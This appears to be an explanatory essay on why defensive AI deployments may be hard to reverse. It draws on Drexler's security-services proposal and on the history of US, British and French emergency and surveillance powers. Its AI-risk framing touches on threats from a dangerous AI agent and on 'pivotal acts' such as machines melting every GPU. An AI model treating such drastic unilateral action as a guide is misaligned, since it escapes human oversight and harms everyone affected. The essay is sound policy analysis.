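# Why defensive AI deployments can be hard to roll back: ratchet effects and dependence

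## The claim that gradual AI defence can be undone

A defensive AI deployment is an AI system used to detect, prevent or respond to threats from people or other AI systems. Governments, companies and the volunteers who maintain shared software already run such systems. Some writers on AI safety want many more, hoping that separate defences added gradually could protect the world from a dangerous AI without a single decisive action. This approach appeals partly because it seems reversible, since people could remove any defence that proved to be a mistake.

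Gradual AI defence can be undone in the narrowest sense, since switching off a program takes seconds. The situation people are left in varies a good deal, even among ordinary deployments.

Most large programs contain errors that an attacker could use to break in. An AI model can read the source code, find possible errors, test whether they are real and report them to the maintainers, who write repairs. The repairs remain if the maintainers later drop the tool. An intrusion monitor, by contrast, protects an organisation's network only while it is running. It learns what ordinary traffic looks like from records of logins, file transfers and connections, and raises an alarm or disconnects a machine when something departs from that pattern. Software that analyses camera footage and alerts an officer to an abandoned bag or a face on a watch list is an intermediate case. The cameras keep recording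 without it, but somebody then has to watch the footage, and the people who used to do that may have moved to other jobs.

### Drexler's services and their use for security

The best-known picture of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, is a single agent that has its own goals, improves itself and acts on the world. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposes a different picture called comprehensive AI services, in which many systems each do a limited job. One of those jobs is building new services, so the collection can grow to cover any task without ever needing a single all-purpose agent. Drexler's favourite example is translation. A translator might need to know a great deal of chemistry, history and psychology, but its task ends once it has translated the text. In an earlier talk with the same title,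 Drexler (2018) described a service as doing "something that someone supposedly wants in bounded time with bounded resources". This picture still includes agents, such as self-driving cars, but they are products with limited jobs, and people choose the broad strategy from options that the systems present.

Drexler does not think that this arrangement removes the danger. The same services would make it easier to build a risky general agent, and he expects somebody to build one unless others actively prevent it. Security services are his answer. He starts from the protections that already exist, such as police, local surveillance, military intelligence and arms control, and imagines far more capable AI doing similar work. The programme has four parts:

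1. Before any threat appears, teams of AI systems compete, some designing attacks and others designing defences. The simulations favour the attackers in quality and give the defenders a huge advantage in resources, so that the winning defences have an ample margin of safety.
2. Governments or other bodies (he leaves open which) put those defences in place in advance.
3. Continuing surveillance collects enough information to set an upper limit on the physical harm that any untrusted actor could do.
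4. Continuing security measures block whatever threats the surveillance finds.

Drexler calls the result an "AI-stable world", one in which people are physically secure whatever the goals of a hostile or badly designed agent. He argues that such a world does not need a general solution to alignment, the problem of giving AI the goals its makers intend.

The last two parts of that programme matter most for reversibility because they have to keep running. Surveillance limits what untrusted actors can do only while it operates, so the defence resembles the intrusion monitor rather than the repaired flaw. Drexler leaves largely open how people would live with a permanent apparatus of this sort and whether they could change it. He sets aside "thorny, path-dependent questions" about people's perceptions, preferences and actions, and lists the "entrenchment of constitutional orders" among the matters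 his sketch raises but does not explore. That is reasonable in a short analysis, but it means the sketch cannot settle whether the apparatus would be reversible.

Still, Drexler's report contains most of what is needed to argue that gradual AI defence would be reversible. Advanced systems will follow simpler ones of the same family, so developers should see small failures before large ones, much as small aircraft crashed before large ones did. Separate components allow people to test and replace one without rebuilding the rest. Drexler expects senior officials to keep strategic decisions in their own hands. Because they normally revise strategies as circumstances change, "adopting a long-term strategy need not entail long-term commitments". In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he compares AI work to the way institutions run large projects, where plans provide for their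 own revision and no single component is critical to the whole.

### The premise, and the alternative to it

Together, these points give the premise at issue, that gradual defence is safer than a single decisive act because people can correct each step. The alternative is a pivotal act, one action, usually imagined as taken with very advanced AI, that ends the danger of anyone building a catastrophic AI. The wiki of LessWrong, a forum for writing on AI risk, defines the term more broadly as an action that makes a large positive difference a billion years later. It also notes that since late 2021 researchers have used the term for events that decisively secure a win or greatly raise its chances. *Pivotal act*, a page on another wiki, gives the example of releasing self-replicating nanoscale machines that melt every GPU, the type of chip used to train AI.

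Gradual defence differs from a pivotal act partly in size. By the standard on the LessWrong wiki, a step that raised the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 51% would be highly desirable but not pivotal. Gradual defence is made of such steps. A commenter on the post *pivotal acts means something specific* expressed the intuition behind it, that people mostly don't make complex systems safer through heroic changes.

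The premise combines two claims: that mistakes will become visible while they are small, and that people will then be able and willing to act on what they see. Drexler gives decent reasons for the first, although they concern failures of the technology (a system that behaves oddly in testing) more than failures of policy (a system that works as designed but should never have been deployed). He offers less support for the second. His remark about revising strategies is about plans, which may be the easiest part to change. A police force that has used a tool for six years may revise its plan and still be unable to return to working without it.

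Drexler himself expects competitive pressure to push people into handing decisions to AI where speed decides the outcome, as in missile defence or high-frequency trading, because those who don't may lose. He thinks strategy is safe from this pressure because it unfolds slowly, but much of defence is fast. If attackers work at machine speed, a government may be free to revise its strategy and still be unable to return the work of responding to attacks to human staff without accepting politically unacceptable losses.

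It is also unclear how gradual the programme would be. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler envisions "rapid, coordinated deployment of verifiably defensive systems at scales that make offense pointless", possibly after a late change of policy under pressure. Such a fast roll-out would leave less time to find small mistakes before many people rely on the systems. It might still be wise, but part of the argument for its safety would apply only to a slower programme.

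### What counts as undoing a deployment

Rollback means removing or switching off a deployed system, power or agency and going back to working without it. A hospital group has not rolled back its intrusion monitor if it switches the monitor off on Friday and on again on Monday because nobody could do the work without it.

The reversal cost is everything that people lose or spend in a rollback: money, time, replacement, retraining and exposure to the threat in the meantime. The price of the software may be the smallest part. Suppose the hospital group wants to drop its monitor because false alarms keep cutting off machines that nurses need. The group has to pay to end the contract, spend months choosing another product or hiring analysts, train them, and run its network with weaker protection until the replacement is ready.

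Much of the difficulty of removing a defensive AI system comes from dependence, meaning that other systems, organisations or skills have adapted to it and would fail or suffer without it. For example, after a company installs an AI network monitor, the night shift may stop reading the logs, another program may start using the monitor's alarms as input, and an insurer may set its premium on the assumption that the monitor is running. People can make these changes without deciding to keep the monitor permanently, or even thinking about its removal.

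Customers can also come to depend on a supplier's pooled experience. Drexler argues that a self-driving car that learned only from its own journeys could not compete with cars whose maker pools the experience of the whole fleet. With *N* vehicles contributing, gathering a given amount of experience takes 1/*N* of the time one vehicle would need, and the training cost per vehicle falls in the same proportion. Intrusion monitoring is plausibly similar, since a supplier with a thousand customers sees attacks on all of them. A customer who left and relied on its own network alone would need about a thousand times as long to meet the same number of attacks. This figure is crude, because networks differ and customers can share warnings by other means, but it shows how reversal can become harder while the customer does nothing except renew the contract.

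A ratchet effect occurs when a measure grows in a crisis and afterwards shrinks by less than it grew, so that each crisis starts from a higher level. For example, a monitoring unit with 100 staff might hire 200 more during a wave of attacks and let 120 of them go afterwards. It would then start the next crisis with 180. If it had let all 200 go, there would have been no ratchet, however large the peak. A ratchet effect does not by itself show that anything went wrong. If attacks also settled at a higher level than before, the larger unit may be about the right size.

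Legislators who foresee this problem sometimes add a sunset clause, which ends a law or programme on a set date unless they renew it. Supporters must then assemble a majority to continue the measure, whereas otherwise opponents would need one to end it. The clause does not directly address dependence, which can grow as easily under a temporary law as under a permanent one.

Lock-in is a state in which changing course is either no longer possible or not worth it to the people who could order it. Arguments about reversibility often fail to distinguish the two. Some things are impossible to undo. For example, once an agency has shared copies of its footage with other agencies that will not give them up, no later vote will bring the copies back. Most deployed systems could be removed, but the people with the authority to remove them have decided, or would decide if asked, that it is not worth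 it.

The second condition depends on how the people with the power to remove a deployment weigh the harm of keeping it against the cost of reversing it. They will order a rollback when they judge the harm to be greater, and will otherwise leave the deployment in place. Lock-in of this kind can therefore end, because a cheaper replacement lowers the reversal cost and a scandal raises the harm they see in keeping the system. The outcome also depends on whose harm they count. A police chief bears the cost of retraining officers, while the people whom the software wrongly flags bear much of the harm, so a system can stay in place even when removing it would leave the city as a whole better off.

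Because *R* includes the protection people would lose, a deployment that works very well will have a high reversal cost and will probably stay in place, which should not be counted as a failure of correction. The evidence counts against the premise only when a deployment stays despite good reason to think it a mistake, or when its reversal cost rises so much after adoption that the people who accepted it as a reversible step can no longer reverse it. Correcting each step is nearly always physically possible, but that does little to show that gradual defence is safe. The argument requires that people will actually make the corrections worth making, and in time.

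### Four layers and four questions

A rollback can also be partial. Any deployment has four layers, and people may remove one of them while the others carry on. For a city whose police use AI to analyse street cameras, they look like this:

| Layer | In the camera example | What may survive if only this layer goes |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | The law or council decision that permits the analysis | The police unit and its software, working under an older and broader law |
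| Organisation | The police unit that handles the alerts | The power to analyse footage, which another unit takes over |
| Supplier | The company that sells and updates the software | The same analysis, on a competitor's product |
| Function | The machine analysis of footage, whoever performs it | The cameras, and the recordings already made |

Headlines tend to present the first three kinds of removal as though they were the fourth. If a council cancels a contract after a scandal but a new company is running the same watch list by the summer, the council has made a real change, but one that makes little difference to the people on the list. Partial removal can still be enough. Changing supplier fixes the problem if the product was insecure, and disbanding a unit may fix it if the unit was abusive. Removing the function is necessary only when the function itself was the mistake.

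Very few defensive AI systems have been in service long enough for anyone to have tried hard to remove them, so much of the evidence has to come from older measures that governments adopted against a threat, many of which used no AI. Four questions make these cases comparable.

1. What did its sponsors promise about ending it? They may have written a sunset clause, announced a trial period, or said only that the measure was temporary, and some will have said nothing.
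2. What came to depend on it? The answer covers other systems, budgets, careers, habits and lost skills, as well as any protection that people could not get in another way.
3. What happened when someone tried to remove it? A deployment that nobody ever tried to remove tells us little about whether removal was possible. A failed attempt is more informative, particularly if the reasons for the failure are on record.
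4. Which layers went? Where the function continued, it matters whether anyone had wanted to end the function in the first place.

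## Emergency powers that outlived the emergency

Scholars have disagreed for decades about how many emergency measures end with the emergency. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the American economic historian Robert Higgs made the best-known case that they tend to have lasting effects. He set out to explain the growth of the United States government, which by conventional measures was three to six times as large in the 1980s as in 1900, according to the Independent Institute, a libertarian think tank. He argued that much of the growth in the state's authority came in a few short episodes, above all the two world wars and the Great Depression, and that after each one the government gave up less authority than it had gained.

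### Higgs's ratchet, stage by stage

Higgs divides each episode into five stages. Government grows at an ordinary rate before the crisis, expands suddenly when the crisis arrives, and stays at its new size while the emergency lasts. It then shrinks, often substantially. Finally, it resumes growing at about its old rate, but from a higher point than it would have reached without the crisis.

That last comparison is stricter than it looks. Suppose a government of size 100 normally grows by 2% a year, but within five years it grows to 200 during a war and shrinks to 130 afterward. It would have reached 110 anyway, so only 20 of the remaining increase is due to the ratchet. The gap also has to last. If growth continues at 2%, the government will stay about 18% larger than it would have been. If growth slows to 1% after the war, the gap closes in about 17 years, and Higgs accepts that the episode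 would then count as temporary.

Higgs cares less about how much a government spends than about what it has the authority to do. An army that hires more soldiers at the going wage makes the government bigger, whereas conscription gives it a new power over people. Higgs argues that governments in a crisis use such powers, instead of raising taxes and buying what they need, because the powers hide costs. The public wants quick action and gives officials more freedom than usual, but its support falls as it notices what the policy costs. A tax bill is very easy to notice, while few people ever add up the costs of conscription, price controls and priority orders for raw materials.

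The usual explanation for the incomplete retreat is that agencies and the people they serve resist cuts. Higgs gives this some credit but doubts that it can explain why judges afterwards read the Constitution differently, or why voters put up with the result. He argues that people learn from the crisis. Officials get better at running controls, while hardly anyone learns anything new about managing without them. Citizens see that elections and newspapers have survived, so the opponents' warnings look exaggerated. Some people have built careers inside the new system. The point about officials' skills applies almost unchanged to an AI intrusion monitor, since its staff get better at running it and get no practice at doing without it.

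Higgs's evidence is mostly historical. He follows particular measures from one crisis to the next, and often finds that an agency closed but its function came back later.

| Measure of the First World War | What the government did afterwards | Where the function returned |
|---|---|---|
| National War Labor Board, which upheld the right to join a union and bargain collectively | Closed it in 1919 | National Industrial Recovery Act (1933) and Wagner Act (1935), with nearly the same guarantees |
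| Trading with the Enemy Act (1917), which let the president control dealings in gold and foreign currency | Left it in force | President Roosevelt's closure of the banks in March 1933, the first step in leaving the gold standard |
| Federal operation of the railways (1918–1920) | Gave the lines back to their owners | A federal board for railway labour disputes (1920), then the Railway Labor Acts of 1926 and 1934 |
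| War Finance Corporation, which made federal loans | Wound it down in the 1920s | Reconstruction Finance Corporation, in the Depression and again in the Second World War |

By 1925, the government had rolled back many of its emergency measures. The railways were private again, and the labour board was gone. But a statute, some court decisions and the memory that such measures were possible remained, and these made the next expansion of government power easier.

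The resemblance between the rules of 1918 and those of 1935 doesn't show that the later rules depended on the earlier ones, and Higgs admitted that he could examine most sectors only superficially. Comparing two slumps supports his argument better. Recessions in the 1890s were nearly as severe as the Great Depression, yet the federal government did almost nothing, and President Cleveland kept the dollar on gold despite heavy political damage. Government spending per head grew by an average of 3.3% a year in the 1890s and by 12.1% a year in the 1930s. Something other than the severity of the slump had changed, and Higgs thinks it was largely the experience of the First World War, although ideas about the role of government were already changing before 1914.

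### Tests on government spending

The British economists Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman had noticed a similar pattern a generation earlier. In *The Growth of Public Expenditure in the United Kingdom* (1961), they found that British government spending rose from about 9% to about 37% of national product between 1890 and 1955, with large jumps at the two world wars. They called this a displacement effect. In quiet times, the taxes people will tolerate limit spending. A war forces taxes above that level, people get used to it, and afterwards the government finds other uses for the money. They relied mainly on the shape of a long series, which makes it hard to tell a jump in spending from a faster upward trend.

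In *Are There Ratchets in the Growth of Federal Government Spending?*, Holcombe (1993) examined US federal spending since 1800 and could clearly identify ratchets only from the First World War and the Depression. The unadjusted data also appear to show ratchets from the Civil War and the Second World War, but Holcombe allowed for two things that can make them misleading. Wars create expenses, such as veterans' pensions and interest on debt, that continue for decades even if the government does nothing new. Spending in one year also resembles spending the year before (serial correlation), so a shock takes time to fade and can look permanent when it isn't.

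Even those two fell close to a lasting change in the growth rate of federal spending early in the century. In Higgs's basic model, government returns to its old rate of growth from a higher level, so a change in the rate itself is a problem for the model. Holcombe thinks the ratchet theory does not explain why the rate changed. In a later essay, *Federal Government Growth Before the New Deal*, he dates the start of modern growth to the Progressive Era, the period of reform before the First World War, and doubts that the government would be much smaller today if Roosevelt had never been president. Higgs had conjectured that crises might also sustain the long-run forces behind government growth, for example because wartime taxes accustomed people to the rates that later paid for the welfare state. That may be true, but it makes his theory harder to distinguish from its rivals. Tullock, in *Government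 Spending*, describes a long level period that lasted until 1929, later than Holcombe's date, and concludes that economists "do not really know why" governments have grown since.

Whether government stays larger after an emergency depends heavily on the measure. The Independent Institute counts 1.9 million federal employees in January 1950 and 3 million in June 2024, but the American population more than doubled over the same period, so federal employment fell relative to population. Higgs can fairly answer that his subject is authority, which a headcount does not capture. New York City's rent controls, for example, date from the Second World War and cost the treasury little, but they have large effects. Econlib's encyclopedia entry *Government Growth* uses them as its example, though it also acknowledges that governments reversed much of their wartime expansion.

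A later study, *Budget Adjustments in Response to Spending Variances*, found ratcheting without a crisis in the budgets of 1,034 Texas school districts from 1995 to 2002. Overspending raised the next budget by more than underspending lowered it. The effect was stronger for spending outside the classroom, and in districts that faced less competition or gave voters less influence. This suggests that weak control matters as well as emergencies. A defensive programme could therefore grow in the same way through uneventful years.

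### America's renewable emergencies

A US president who declares a national emergency gains powers that other laws provide for emergencies. In the 1970s a Senate committee found four old declarations still in force, the earliest from Roosevelt's first week in office in 1933. Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976, which ended the powers resting on those declarations in 1978, 45 years after the oldest one. *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, 2026) explains that under the Act an emergency ends automatically after one year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it, and that Congress can also end it. Congress intended the one-year limit to prevent a repetition.

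The first emergency that a president declared under these rules is still in effect. On 14 November 1979, ten days after militants seized the US embassy in Tehran, President Carter declared an emergency and froze Iranian government property. The hostages came home in January 1981. Trump (2025), in the Federal Register notice *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran*, extended the emergency for another year, nearly 46 years after Carter declared it. He wrote that relations with Iran had "not yet normalized" and that the process of carrying out the agreements of 19 January 1981 was "ongoing".

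The Algiers Accords, which freed the American hostages in Iran, also set up a tribunal in The Hague for financial claims between the two countries. The American orders that carried out the accords relied on emergency powers, so settling the crisis became a reason to continue the emergency. This is a fairly clear case of dependence, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the sanctions statute lets a president keep some controls on foreign property after an emergency ends. The simpler reason is probably that a president can renew the emergency with one short notice, while ending it would look like a concession to Iran.

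It is also unclear whether ending the emergency over Iran would have been right. The two countries have been hostile throughout, and in 2026 the United States blockaded Iranian oil exports from April, lifted the blockade in June and restored it on 14 July (The Times of Israel, *Iran says it will use all available tools against US naval blockade*, 2026). A second Iran emergency, which President Clinton declared in 1995, also remains in force and was last renewed in March 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). Its 2018 renewal came two months late because the previous one had been issued early. The emergency had technically lapsed under the sunset clause, but the sanctions continued.

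The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* put the number of US national emergencies in effect at 48 by March 2026, up from 43 in 2024. That rise is not enough to show a ratchet, because the totals leave out emergencies that ended. In the Brennan Center's list, *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, 34 of the first 65 emergencies, which run up to May 2020, were no longer in effect in June 2026. Only six of the 29 declared before 2001 were still in effect. Presidents ended the emergencies over South Africa in 1991, Haiti in 1994 and Liberia in 2015, generally after the situation they concerned had changed. The 2009 swine flu emergency expired because no president continued it.

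Some of these endings changed very little. Six times between 1983 and 2001, a president declared an emergency to keep export controls running after the ordinary statute had lapsed. Five of the six emergencies count as ended, but the controls have continued throughout, sometimes under a statute and sometimes under an emergency. In 2014 President Obama withdrew the main provisions of a 2003 emergency over Iraq but left the emergency itself in place, and it remains in effect. An ending can also be reversed. Trump declared an emergency at the southern border in February 2019 and vetoed a resolution to terminate it that both houses of Congress had passed. President Biden ended the emergency on 20 January 2021, and Trump reinstated it exactly four years later.

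Part of the rising total comes from a higher rate of new declarations. The Spokesman-Review (2025) reported an average of about seven per four-year term between 1981 and the start of Trump's second term. Obama declared 12 in eight years. Trump declared 13 in his first term and had already declared eight in his second when WBHM published *Trump is invoking emergency powers at a record rate*. This is accumulation more than a ratchet in Higgs's sense, since each emergency has its own subject and many do end. But the total grows when a government adds measures faster than it removes them, even if it could remove any one of them quite easily.

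### Britain's temporary act

On 21 November 1974, bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. Eight days later, Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act. The Act let police arrest a suspect without a warrant and hold them for 48 hours. The Home Secretary could extend this by five days and could also bar a person from Great Britain without a trial, which in practice often meant sending a British citizen back to Northern Ireland. Roy Jenkins, the Home Secretary at the time, himself called the powers draconian. The Act would expire after six months unless Parliament renewed it.

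Parliament renewed the powers every time, and passed new versions of the Act in 1976, 1984 and 1989. Opponents could vote to end them at least once a year for most of this period. The Labour Party, whose own government had written the Act, voted against renewal for much of its time in opposition and lost. The Irish Republican Army continued its bombing campaign into the 1990s, and few ministers would have wanted to risk an attack soon after letting the law lapse.

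When peace in Northern Ireland looked possible, the government asked Lord Lloyd, a senior judge, what counter-terrorism law the country would need if the violence there ended for good. He reported in 1996 that it would still need a permanent law, because of terrorism from other sources. The Terrorism Act 2000 followed, two years after the Good Friday peace agreement. Its main powers had no expiry date and applied throughout the United Kingdom, and its definition of terrorism covered any political, religious or ideological cause. The conflict that had justified the earlier temporary law had subsided, but Parliament kept the powers for a different purpose.

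Still, Parliament did not keep all of the 1974 Act's powers. The government let the power to exclude people lapse in 1998, and the new Act left it out. The new Act also required a judge, rather than a minister, to approve detention beyond 48 hours. Special provisions for Northern Ireland ended in 2007. The limit on detention before charge rose to 14 days and then, in 2006, to 28. The 28-day limit needed regular renewal, and in 2011 a new government let it fall back to 14. The record of correction is mixed, because the harshest power took 24 years to remove and extended detention before charge remained.

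### France's state of emergency

The French emergency was much shorter, and it is a clearer example of a failed attempt to end one. President Hollande declared it on the night of 13 November 2015, as gunmen and bombers killed 130 people in and around Paris. He used a 1955 law written for the war in Algeria. It let officials order home searches and confine people to their addresses without a judge's prior approval, and they carried out more than 4,000 searches over two years.

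On 14 July 2016 President François Hollande announced that France's state of emergency would end later that month. That evening a man drove a lorry into the crowd at the Bastille Day celebrations in Nice and killed 86 people. Parliament extended the emergency within days, and it lasted until 1 November 2017. The government could hardly remove a protection in the week of an attack, when politicians and voters saw far more risk in doing so than they had the day before. That was reason enough to extend the emergency, even without a belief that its powers would have prevented the attack, which happened while they were in force.

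President Macron, elected in 2017, wanted to end the emergency and let it expire as a new law took effect. The law kept four of the emergency powers in a narrower form. Officials could still set up security zones around events, close places of worship, search homes and restrict a suspect's movements. Searches now needed a judge's authorisation, and officials could no longer put a suspect under house arrest, only confine them to an area no smaller than a whole municipality. Parliament set these four powers to expire at the end of 2020, then extended them to July 2021 and made them permanent that month.

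Defenders of the law can say, with some justification, that France corrected its policy as it should have, by trying broad powers, keeping the ones it found useful and adding safeguards. Critics can point out that by 2021 the state no longer had to declare an emergency to intrude on people as much as it had under the 2015 emergency. Both descriptions are accurate. This is a clear example of a ratchet effect, because the legal authority for the emergency ended completely while the powers continued under tighter control. Whether it was also a mistake depends on how many attacks the four powers prevented, which outsiders can't easily find out.

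### Pandemic measures that ended

COVID-19 is the largest recent counter-example to the idea of a general ratchet in emergency powers. In 2020 governments closed schools and borders, confined people to their homes and banned meetings, on a scale that no terrorism law has approached. Very little of this survived. The US emergency ended on 10 April 2023, when a resolution of Congress became law, according to the Brennan Center. The White House had already planned to let it end a month later. Most of Britain's Coronavirus Act expired on schedule after two years, and France ended its separate health emergency in the summer of 2022.

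Congress has repeatedly extended the emergency rules that let Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, pay for video appointments, mostly because patients and doctors like them. Few people would call this kind of dependence a failure.

Higgs's idea about hidden costs offers one explanation for the difference between the pandemic and terrorism cases. Nearly everybody felt the burden of closed schools and cancelled weddings, and could see when it ended. The Terrorism Act 2000 places a considerable burden on a small number of suspects, but most British people notice no effect on themselves. The comparison does not isolate the effect of visibility, however, because vaccines also made the disease much less dangerous, and there is no equivalent for terrorism. If visibility does matter, defensive AI is closer to the terrorism case, because monitoring software usually works in the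 background and most of the people it monitors never learn that it has made a mistake about someone else.

### Posner and Vermeule's objection

The strongest attack on the idea of a general ratchet comes from two American law professors, Posner and Vermeule (2003). In *Accommodating Emergencies*, they argue that judges should give the executive more room in emergencies and that the ratchet is largely imaginary. They are answering lawyers who think that judges should enforce constitutional rights just as strictly in an emergency as in normal times, partly because any power the executive gains in a crisis will remain afterwards. Bradley (2013) describes a version of this worry, in which a government may use a perceived emergency to ratchet up its power, and the precedents may then distort the law in normal times.

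Posner and Vermeule argue that the ratchet theory lacks a mechanism that would let powers rise but stop them from falling. If political forces can expand powers, it isn't obvious why other forces can't reduce them once the danger has passed. They also find the theory's assumptions about the people who agree to emergency measures implausible. If temporary powers always became permanent, citizens and legislators would learn this and refuse their consent, or ask for more in return. They think long-term changes in technology and population better explain the trends that alarm civil libertarians, such as the growth of presidential power, and they say individual rights have expanded over the same period. They reject the optimistic version of the ratchet theory too.

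This overlaps with Holcombe's result. Both find a long-run trend where others see a series of emergencies, and the American list supports them up to a point, since more than half of the older emergencies ended. But the claim that there is no mechanism seems too strong. France in July 2016 shows one. A politician who keeps an unnecessary power faces small consequences spread over many years, while one who gives up a power just before an attack may lose his career. This asymmetry doesn't require anyone to be irrational or forgetful. It favors keeping powers for as long as the threat seems real and weakens when the threat visibly ends, which fits the emergencies over South Africa and COVID-19 as well as those that remained in force.

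The learning argument also assumes that the people who consent to a measure are the ones it burdens. British voters who knew in 1974 that the Act might last could still have supported it, because hardly any of them expected to spend a week in a police cell.

Posner and Vermeule also object that the lasting changes emergencies leave are not necessarily bad, and an explanation of this kind does not answer that objection. In *Emergencies and Political Change* (2004), a reply to the legal scholar Mark Tushnet, they credit American crises with the emancipation of the slaves, social security and the regulation of labour, and they note that women gained the vote in the wake of the First World War. An emergency can break up a bad status quo that ordinary politics could not shift. It also reveals dangers that people had underestimated, which can justify more protection afterwards.

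Tushnet had argued that some officials want certain policies before an emergency and use the looser politics of a crisis to enact them. Posner and Vermeule agree that this happens, but answer that officials' motives are no worse in emergencies than at other times. In a third article, *Emergencies and Democratic Failure*, they argue that democratic failure is no more likely in emergencies either. Even if they are right about motives, Tushnet's point matters for reversibility, because an official who wanted a power for its own sake has no reason to give it up when the danger that justified it has passed.

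Statistics across countries give some reason to doubt the claim about democratic failure. *Autocratization by Decree* (Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney, 2021) examined 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to become less democratic under a state of emergency than without one. This is a relative increase, so if the ordinary risk were 4% a year, it would rise to 7%, and most emergencies would still not make a country less democratic. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because a leader who already means to weaken a democracy has a reason to declare an emergency, and a war or an insurgency may harm democracy whether or not anyone declares one.

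The result does point to a risk that counting expired laws would miss. Even if a state of emergency and its powers end on schedule, they may leave behind a weaker parliament, a frightened press or a more compliant court, the institutions that would have to correct the next mistake.

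## American surveillance laws: one ended, one still running after it lapsed

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush secretly ordered the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, to collect phone and internet data without the usual court orders. Two large programmes came out of that order. One gathered records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, and later relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act. Congress banned it in 2015. The NSA shut down a narrower successor in 2019 and lost the legal authority for it in 2020. The other programme collects foreigners' messages through American companies, under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). That authority lapsed on 12 June 2026, but the collection continued. Both laws had sunset clauses, so the clauses alone can't explain why one programme ended and the other didn't.

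### Phone records under Section 215

Section 215 let the FBI ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, to order a business to hand over records relevant to a terrorism investigation. In 2006 the government persuaded the court that nearly every phone record in the country was relevant, arguing that analysts could not find hidden connections without the whole set. Phone companies then sent the NSA daily lists of who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what was said. The agency kept each record for five years.

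An analyst could start from a number with a suspected link to terrorism and follow its contacts through three steps. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body, calculated that if each number had 75 new contacts, the first step would reach 75 numbers, the second 5,625 and the third 421,875. The NSA started from fewer than 300 numbers in 2012, but each could bring in the records of several hundred thousand people who were not suspected of anything.

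Congress renewed Section 215 several times before 2013, but the public and many legislators did not know how the government was using it. That changed in June 2013, when *The Guardian* published a court order leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. Officials defended the programme and said the NSA's surveillance had helped disrupt 54 terrorist plots or other events.

The oversight board examined a dozen cases that the agencies had presented as successes for the phone records. In January 2014 it reported that it had found none involving a threat to the United States in which the records made a concrete difference to the outcome. In one case the agencies had used the records to identify an unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent about $8,500 to the Somali militant group al-Shabaab. He was not planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might have found him anyway. Three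 of the five members recommended ending the programme. Rachel Brand, one of the two dissenters, argued that its usefulness might not become clear until there was another large plot. Her argument is a fair one for any form of insurance, but it would also justify keeping almost any programme forever.

Some NSA officials had already reached a similar view. The Associated Press reported in 2015 that they had proposed dropping the programme before the leak because it cost a lot and produced little. Once the programme was public, the agency's leaders defended it strongly. The NSA may have been close to ending the programme quietly, and the leak may have delayed that, although it also gave outsiders their first chance to object.

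### The end of the phone records programme

Section 215 was due to expire on 1 June 2015. A few weeks earlier, a federal appeals court in New York had ruled that it had never authorised bulk collection. Supporters of a simple renewal did not have the votes in the Senate, so the authority lapsed for a day before Congress passed the USA Freedom Act. Under the new law, phone companies kept the records, and the NSA needed the surveillance court's approval for each number it wanted to start from. It could then obtain records up to two steps away from that number. Bulk collection stopped that November, after a six-month transition.

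Even under the successor system, the NSA received 534 million call records in 2017, including duplicates, for 40 targets. In 2018 it announced that it was deleting every record it had received under the system since 2015, because companies had sent some that it had no right to hold. It stopped using the system in early 2019. The oversight board later found that the system had cost about $100 million over four years and led to 15 intelligence reports, only two of which told the FBI something it did not already know. One of those two led to an investigation.

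The administration nevertheless asked Congress in August 2019 to renew the authority permanently. It had given up the function but wanted to keep the legal power in case it became useful. The authority lapsed on 15 March 2020 and was not restored, partly because of an unrelated dispute. Both houses passed bills to restore it, but the versions differed, and the House abandoned its final vote in May after President Trump threatened a veto. He was angry about the FBI's surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to his campaign, under a different part of FISA.

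Nothing has replaced the function of tracing contacts through a large store of Americans' call records. The FBI can still get a particular suspect's records with a subpoena or a national security letter, an administrative demand that needs no judge. It can also use an older and narrower version of Section 215, and the lapsed version still covers investigations that began before March 2020. Civil liberties groups also worry about the government buying personal data from commercial brokers. Common Dreams' *Coalition Says Don't Renew Spying Power in NDAA* describes a letter in which they asked congressional leaders to end this practice and noted that AI makes it cheaper to analyse such data at scale. Even so, this is one of the clearest cases of a government ending both a surveillance programme and the function it served.

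### What Section 702 allows

Section 702 lets the government collect the communications of non-Americans it reasonably believes to be abroad, without a court order for each person. American phone, email and cloud companies must help. When a target in Karachi emails a cousin in Ohio, the cousin's side of the conversation enters the government's database too. An FBI agent can later search the database for the cousin's email address, and usually needs approval from inside the FBI but not from a judge.

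An early attempt to run the programme with individual orders lasted only a few months. *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) describes how the surveillance court approved the programme as a whole in January 2007, then in May insisted on approving each target itself. The Bush administration complained that this took considerable resources and left an "intelligence gap". By August, Congress had passed a temporary law that removed the requirement. The evidence for the gap comes mainly from the administration, but the episode shows how quickly the government pushed back when a court tried to undo part of the programme.

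Congress has set an expiry date every time it has extended the authority.

| Law | New expiry date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| Protect America Act, August 2007 | February 2008 | Allowed collection without individual orders |
| FISA Amendments Act, July 2008 | End of 2012 | Created Section 702 |
| Renewal in December 2012 | End of 2017 | None |
| Renewal in January 2018 | End of 2023 | Required rules for searching the data |
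| Defence bill, December 2023 | April 2024 | None |
| Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, April 2024 | 20 April 2026 | Restricted FBI searches, but widened the range of companies and subjects |
| Short extension, spring 2026 | 12 June 2026 | More time to negotiate |

The 2024 law shows why it is hard to say whether the programme has grown or shrunk. It permanently barred the NSA from collecting messages that merely mention a target. But it also added drug trafficking to the subjects on which the agencies could gather intelligence, and extended the duty to help to any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, with exceptions such as restaurants and homes. Goitein (2026), a lawyer at the Brennan Center, argued in Senate testimony that this vastly expanded the programme's potential reach.

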